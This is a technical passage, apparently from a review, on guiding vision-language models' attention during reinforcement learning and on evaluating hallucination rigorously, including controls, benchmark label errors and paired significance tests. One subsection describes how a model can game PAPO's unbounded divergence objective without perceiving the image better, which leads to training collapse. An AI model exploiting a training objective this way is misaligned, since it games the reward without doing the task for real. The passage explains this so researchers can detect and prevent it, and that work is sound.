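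Signs of this failure were visible without retraining on random regions. Training accuracy dropped, and both methods also lowered accuracy on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same, from 64.4% to 61.3%.

### What a shuffled-target control must compare

Present methods could have side effects of their own. Reinforced Attention Learning may limit how far the model drifts, and V-STAR produces updates from groups that would otherwise produce none. A shuffled-target control separates such effects from the content of the target. It needs three runs with the same data and settings, one without guidance, one with the true target and one with a scrambled target at the same strength. If $A$ is the score of each run,

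$$A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{none}}=(A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{shuffled}})+(A_{\text{shuffled}}-A_{\text{none}}).$$

The first bracket measures the effect of the content, and the second measures the effect of everything else. For HINT with fixed random regions, the content accounts for 0.1 points of the 8.1-point gain, and everything else accounts for 8.0.

The run without guidance is essential because a scrambled target can make results worse than no guidance. Random boxes did this with EASE, so the 5.6-point gap between true and random boxes overstates the gain over the unguided run, which was 2.2 points. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that VAttnPO with a shuffled reference scored below GRPO. EASE and VAttnPO therefore pass a test that HINT and SCR failed, at least for accuracy on the benchmarks used.

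The scrambled target should resemble the true one as closely as possible. A random box often lands on empty background, which makes the true box look good by comparison. A stricter control would use the box for a different question about the same image, so that the target still covers a real object or label. The runs should also use several random seeds and include hallucination tests, because a target could improve accuracy through its content and reduce hallucination through a side effect, or the reverse.

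### Measuring dependence by masking the image

Masking the image shows whether it affects a word by any route through the network, without relying on attention weights. *Faithful-MR1* uses this test to find vision-dependent words, and VPPO, one of its baselines, uses it to decide which tokens to train. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) computes the same divergence, here called $S_t$, for each token, but corrupts the image without using boxes to specify what to hide.

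Most tokens in a trace have a very low $S_t$. Those with high values are mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical words. VPPO updates the model only on the 40% of tokens in each rollout that depend most on the image. It also multiplies the rollout's advantage by

$$\alpha_i=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\frac{\bar S_i-\bar S_{\min}}{\bar S_{\max}-\bar S_{\min}},$$

where $\bar S_i$ is the rollout's average dependence, and $\bar S_{\min}$ and $\bar S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest averages in the batch. The lower limit $\beta_{\min}$ is 0.9, and the upper limit varies by batch.

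The results below are averages over eight reasoning benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| GRPO | 53.1% |
| DAPO | 55.0% |
| DAPO on a random 40% of tokens | 54.8% |
| DAPO on the 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7% |
| DAPO on the 40% that depend most on the image | 57.1% |
| Full VPPO | 57.5% |

The random selection serves as a control, as a shuffled target would. It did not help, which suggests that image dependence identifies tokens worth training. Huang and colleagues explain the weaker result for entropy by noting that a model is often confident about a number it has read from the image. V-STAR's main attention reward would miss such tokens for the same reason.

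At 32 billion parameters, VPPO's lead over DAPO was smaller, 64.6% to 63.5%. None of these benchmarks measures hallucination. Like other methods that multiply the advantage, VPPO has the drawback of increasing the penalty on a wrong rollout that depends heavily on the image.

### Making dependence an objective

PAPO, or Perception-Aware Policy Optimization, goes further and trains the model to depend on the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, first examined 200 errors from a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misperceiving the image. Their method hides a large part of the image, typically 60% of its patches chosen at random, and compares the probability of the same response $o$ with and without the hidden patches:

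$$\rho=\frac{\pi(o\mid q,I)}{\pi(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})} .$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $q$ is the question, $I$ is the image and $I_{\text{mask}}$ is the masked copy. The full objective adds three terms to GRPO's,

$$J_{\text{PAPO}}=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mask}}]-\eta_1H[\pi]-\eta_2H[\pi_{\text{mask}}],$$

where $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ is the model with the masked image, $H$ is entropy, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights. Wang and colleagues compute the divergence as $\rho-\ln\rho-1$. If "40" has a probability of 0.9 with the full drawing and 0.2 with the masked one, $\rho$ is 4.5 and the divergence is about 2.0. Unlike VPPO's weights, this term has its own gradient, and it applies to every rollout, whether or not the answer is right.

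PAPO improved average accuracy in all five comparisons, each over the same nine test scores:

| Model | Method extended | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |

PAPO's largest gain, 17.5% in relative terms, is over a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, DAPO had a small entropy penalty and scored 55.0%, compared with 55.3% for PAPO. In the 7-billion-parameter GRPO comparison, the score on one counting test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about three-fifths of the average gain.

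The best evidence on hallucination is a repeat of the manual error analysis, in which perception errors fell by 30.5%. PAPO also did not seem to make models rely on images indiscriminately, since it matched or beat the baselines when the researchers added images of random noise to text-only questions.

### How a model can exploit PAPO's objective

The divergence has no upper limit, and a model can raise it without reading the image any better. In the example above, suppose the probability of "40" stays at 0.9 with the full drawing but falls from 0.2 to 0.002 with the masked one. The divergence then rises from 2.0 to about 443, although the model reads the full drawing no better than before.

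Giving the objective too much weight made the models collapse. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 0.04 in the 3-billion-parameter model reduced average accuracy from 49.9% to 34.4%, below GRPO's 47.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model was more sensitive. Without the entropy terms, it collapsed at 0.02 and its reasoning traces contained unrelated words. Hiding the entire image also made collapse more likely.

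Wang and colleagues identify several warning signs. The perception loss drops sharply as the answer reward collapses, more tokens reach the upper clipping limit, and entropy rises with both the full and the masked image. The two entropy terms in the objective counter the rise in entropy. In the larger model, they prevented the collapse at 0.02 and gave the best accuracy of the remedies tested, but did not prevent it at 0.04.

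A model can also depend strongly on the image and still misread it. Anyone who uses masking in the training objective therefore needs to test accuracy separately, for example with image pairs like Ye and colleagues' plots, where only the relevant point moves.

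## Testing whether hallucination fell and reasoning accuracy held

A trainer who claims success has to show that the guidance reduced hallucination and that any loss of reasoning accuracy was too small to matter. Average scores are not enough to establish either, because a gain in visual search can offset a loss in mathematics, and a gain over the untrained model may come entirely from the answer reward.

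### The training runs to compare

Every run should start from the same checkpoint and use the same questions, rollouts per question and evaluation settings. The guided model then needs at least four rivals:

| Rival training run | What a lead over it would show |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, same number of updates | Guidance adds something to checking answers |
| Outcome reward, same total computation | More ordinary training would not have done as well |
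| Outcome reward plus a check on the visual facts in the trace | Guidance achieves something that a judge of text does not |
| Guidance with a scrambled target | The content of the target matters |

Zheng and colleagues come close to the ideal for the first row. They matched the settings of their GRPO and VAttnPO runs and fixed the endpoint in advance instead of picking the checkpoint with the best test score. Even with matched updates, though, an attention method needs more computation because it also has to extract and compare attention weights. A reward like PaLMR's would suit the third row.

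Scrambling is harder when the training signal is a reward with no map of target positions. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a useful design for this case. Its attention reward scores how much attention falls on an image's foreground. The control keeps the foreground mask, the formula and the 0-to-1 range, but the score no longer reflects where the model attends.

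The guided and baseline methods should each be run with several seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one guided run and one baseline run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4 points, from the seeds alone. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to $\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.6 points.

The trainer should report hallucination, perception and reasoning scores separately, and give the average trace length with each. Liu and colleagues point out that a short trace with few hallucinations and weak reasoning can have the same average score as a long trace with many hallucinations and strong reasoning. Guidance sometimes shortens traces, so a fair comparison also needs a baseline with traces of similar length.

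Counting false statements is not enough either. A trace with two false visual claims out of ten has twice as many hallucinations as a trace with one out of five, but the same error rate. A model can also lower its count by leaving out facts the solution needs, so evaluations should report the share of necessary facts it states alongside the error rate.

### Label errors and saturation in POPE

For each of 500 images from the COCO dataset, the usual version of POPE has six questions, three with the answer "yes" and three with "no". The three variants share the "yes" questions and differ in how the absent objects in the "no" questions are chosen. The hardest variant uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

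The answer key comes from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all the images. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. In one image, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle.

These errors can reward hallucination, which POPE is supposed to detect. In each variant, about 140 of the 1,500 questions labelled "yes" ask about an object that is absent, so a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong. If training led a model to change its answer from "yes" to "no" on 40 of these, its accuracy on the variant's 3,000 questions would fall by 1.3 points, more than the 0.46 points VAttnPO gained over GRPO on POPE.

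Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first place to tenth by F1 score. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. *SpecLook* (2026), which introduces a method for answering visual questions, applied the new labels to 234 answers that the original key marked wrong. Of these, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were clear errors.

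A trainer can use the corrected labels without extra work, but they don't make the test much harder. Many models still get over 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a test with absent objects that are harder to rule out, such as DASH-B.

### Different scores under the name HallusionBench

Models have more room to improve on HallusionBench, but papers use different parts of it. *HallusionBench* (2023) describes 1,129 questions about 346 figures. The *hallusion bench* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool, lists 951 questions in the image portion, which the tool uses by default. *Revisit What You See* (2025) uses 591 questions that require the image.

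The scoring rule also varies. Accuracy per question gives credit for each correct answer, while accuracy per figure gives credit only if every answer about a figure is correct. A model that correctly answers two of three questions about a chart scores 67% per question and 0% per figure. Such choices may explain part of the wide spread in published scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Neither POPE nor HallusionBench grades the reasoning trace. *Attend to Evidence* used 903 HallusionBench questions to examine whether misplaced attention accompanies hallucination, and it counted every incorrect response as hallucinated. Under that definition, a response that reads a chart correctly but makes an arithmetic error is a hallucination, while one that misreads the chart but happens to answer correctly is not.

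### Grading hallucination inside the trace

*MM-THEBench* grades both. Huang and colleagues took questions from eight existing datasets, including HallusionBench and MathVision, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the steps needed to answer each one. Human annotators then revised the steps. The average question has 4.2 steps, about half of which involve perception.

Qwen3-32B, a language model that receives no image, grades each response. It checks the final answer, divides the trace into steps and matches these with the reference steps. Precision is the share of the tested model's steps that are correct and relevant, and recall is the share of the necessary steps that the tested model produced. For each item on a list of the question's key facts and inferences, Qwen3-32B also marks whether the trace satisfies the item and whether it hallucinates there. The last two columns below use these marks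 to give scores from 0 to 100 for perception and for freedom from any kind of hallucination.

| Model | Correct answers | Step precision | Step recall | Perception | Freedom from hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 60.0% | 20.1% | 51.6% | 61.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 70.6% | 23.4% | 58.3% | 69.3 | 94.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61.1% | 25.6% | 53.6% | 68.1 | 93.4 |
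| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 21.9% | 56.2% | 70.1 | 92.4 |
| o3 | 65.6% | 37.5% | 59.6% | 71.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.9% | 39.6% | 59.2% | 68.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3% | 39.9% | 70.2% | 80.5 | 95.7 |

These models are from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The last three have hidden internal traces, so Huang and colleagues graded steps that the models wrote on request. This probably explains much of the three models' higher precision, since an explanation written for a reader contains fewer detours. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the original reference steps, which gives it an advantage.

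Fewer than 15% of correct answers followed a hallucinated trace, compared with more than 30% of incorrect ones. But the hallucination measure has limits for comparing two versions of one model. It covers only the items on the list, so the judge can miss a false statement about another part of the picture. The 8-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter Qwen models differ by only 2.5 points, so the effect of a change in training would be hard to detect. The annotations may also be noisy, because the final quality check required only that fewer than 30% of a sample fail. On 300 instances, the judge's estimate of answer accuracy was within 1% of the human estimate. A trainer should repeat that comparison for individual steps, with people who don't know which model wrote each trace.

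Other recent benchmarks divide the trace differently. In answers to medical questions, *ClinHallu* (2026) separates visual evidence, medical knowledge and the combination of the two. *ReactBench* (2026) uses traces to look for the cause of each hallucination. For plain image descriptions, a trainer can apply the simpler CHAIR metric to the trace, as Fang and colleagues did.

### Sampling error on HallusionBench

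VAttnPO scored 73.82% on HallusionBench, compared with 71.61% for GRPO. The test evidently used only the benchmark's image portion, because these scores match 702 and 681 correct answers out of that portion's 951 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of the full 1,129 gives either score. The improvement therefore amounts to 21 questions.

If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

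$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7161\times0.2839+0.7382\times0.2618}{951}}\approx0.020,$$

or 2.0 percentage points. The gain of 2.2 points is barely larger. A 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 6.2.

This calculation discards useful information, because both models answered the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. A paired test uses only the disagreements. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only VAttnPO answered correctly, $c$ the number that only GRPO did, and $n$ the total. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

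$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

The published totals fix $b-c$ at 21 but leave $b+c$ open. Three possible cases show how much it matters:

| Only VAttnPO correct | Only GRPO correct | Standard error | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 178 | 2.0 points | 0.28 |
| 111 | 90 | 1.5 points | 0.14 |
| 61 | 40 | 1.1 points | 0.04 |

The first row is roughly what two unrelated models with these scores would produce. Two models trained from the same checkpoint should agree more often. If they disagreed on fewer than about 115 questions, or 12% of the test, the gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Anyone with both sets of answers can count the disagreements in minutes. Sharing such data is practical, as AIMS's *HallusionBench* page, from a group at Stanford, already has released responses to each of the same 951 questions.

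Several questions often concern the same figure, which works in the other direction. A model that misreads a chart may get all of them wrong, so they count for less than the same number of separate questions. With $m$ questions per figure and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

The full benchmark has about 3.3 questions per figure. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the standard error in the last row would rise from 1.1 to about 1.4 points, and the gain would no longer pass the threshold. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same question. The remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole figures, with all their questions.

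*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever a paper compares models. A paired test accounts only for variation from the choice of questions, not from the training seed, so a trainer should compute the difference for each pair of training runs and report how much it varies.

Testing on many benchmarks also makes a false positive more likely. At the 5% significance threshold, 20 comparisons with no real effect will produce one apparent effect on average. Researchers can avoid picking the favourable results afterwards by choosing one hallucination test and one reasoning test as decisive before training.

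### Showing that reasoning accuracy held

To test whether accuracy held, the trainer should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, say 1 point, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a real loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its bounds in advance, although it studies changes in language models' behaviour rather than visual reasoning.

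Suppose a guided model and its baseline score exactly the same on 1,000 mathematics problems and disagree on 10% of them. The standard error of the paired difference is $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or 1 point. The one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 times that, so the test excludes only losses larger than about 1.6 points. Excluding a loss of 1 point would take

$$n=\frac{1.645^2\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx2{,}700$$

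problems. Combining several mathematics benchmarks can supply that many, provided the trainer also reports each one, since a gain on one type of problem could cover a loss on another.

The same paper uses a null test that would suit this purpose. It compares two samples from one unchanged model, so the true difference is zero. If the procedure still shows an effect, its error estimates are too small.

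### Removing or replacing the image at evaluation

A model can answer some visual questions from the wording alone. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models on 960 questions with and without the image. Accuracy was 49 to 60% without the image and 57 to 94% with it. The researchers then repeated the analysis for each model using only the questions it had missed without the image. This step would be sensible for hallucination tests too.

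A single test with the images removed can overstate how many visual tasks a model can reliably solve without them. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried 522 visual tasks three times each with the images and videos removed. It passed 67 at least once but only 4 all three times. Most of its successes were guesses between two options.

To apply this to attention guidance, the trainer tests both the guided model and the baseline with and without images. Suppose the baseline scores 72% with images and 50% without. If the guided model scores 74% and 52%, both scores have risen by 2 points, so the gain probably doesn't come from better use of the image. If it scores 72% and 45%, the gap has widened only because the model has become worse at guessing without the image. Better use of the image should raise the score with images and leave the score without them about the same.

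Removing the whole image is a crude test. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models fell to near chance on POPE without an image. Yet randomly deleting 75% of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Some of the deleted information may remain in neighbouring tokens, but blacking out parts of the picture had a similarly small effect.

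They then took POPE questions where the object was present and altered the object alone. They blacked out its exact shape, blacked out the whole box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers:

| Model | Original | Shape hidden | Box hidden | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
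| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A black silhouette can still reveal the object it covers, so "yes" is often a reasonable guess in the second column. Replacing the object tests hallucination more directly, because the right answer becomes "no". Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model in several attention experiments, still answered "yes" about a third of the time, presumably because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object. Ordinary POPE accuracy does not show this.

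A yes-or-no answer can also stay the same while the model becomes less sure. Lan and colleagues track this with the margin

$$\Delta=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no}).$$

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 and "no" takes the rest, the answer is still "yes", but $\Delta$ drops from 2.9 to 0.4. A guided model that uses the object itself should show a larger drop than the baseline when the object disappears, and should give fewer wrong answers.

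Replacement also works for reasoning problems. In the triangle example, changing the label at A from 40° to 50° should change the answer from 80° to 70°. Swapping the labels at A and B leaves the answer at 80°, so the trainer has to check whether the trace now gives A as 60° and B as 40°.

### What a rise in attention share shows

Papers on attention guidance often report that the trained model attends more to the image. This confirms that training worked as designed, as a falling loss does. Qian and colleagues reward attention share directly, so a rise in it is expected even if the model reads the image no better. The foreground reward in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* likewise concentrated attention, reducing a measure of its spread from 0.773 to 0.683.

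If attention does not change, a gain in accuracy would need another explanation. If attention rises, the tests with altered images can show whether the answers and traces now follow the evidence more closely. If the scrambled-target run does equally well on these tests, the placement of attention did not cause the improvement.

### The size of the models tested

Most of the published evidence on attention guidance comes from open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, although An and colleagues tested *NAS-PO* at up to 32 billion, so it is hard to extrapolate to much larger models. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 69.3 on perception in *MM-THEBench*, which shows that larger models still make visual errors. But their mix of perception and reasoning errors may differ from that of smaller models. For InternVL3.5-241B, the correlation between trace length and hallucination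 was 0.23 for reasoning and 0.10 for perception. If long traces in large models mostly produce faulty inferences, directing attention to the image would address the smaller part of the problem. A test at that scale should therefore include the step-reward baseline, which can penalize a bad inference as well as a misread label.
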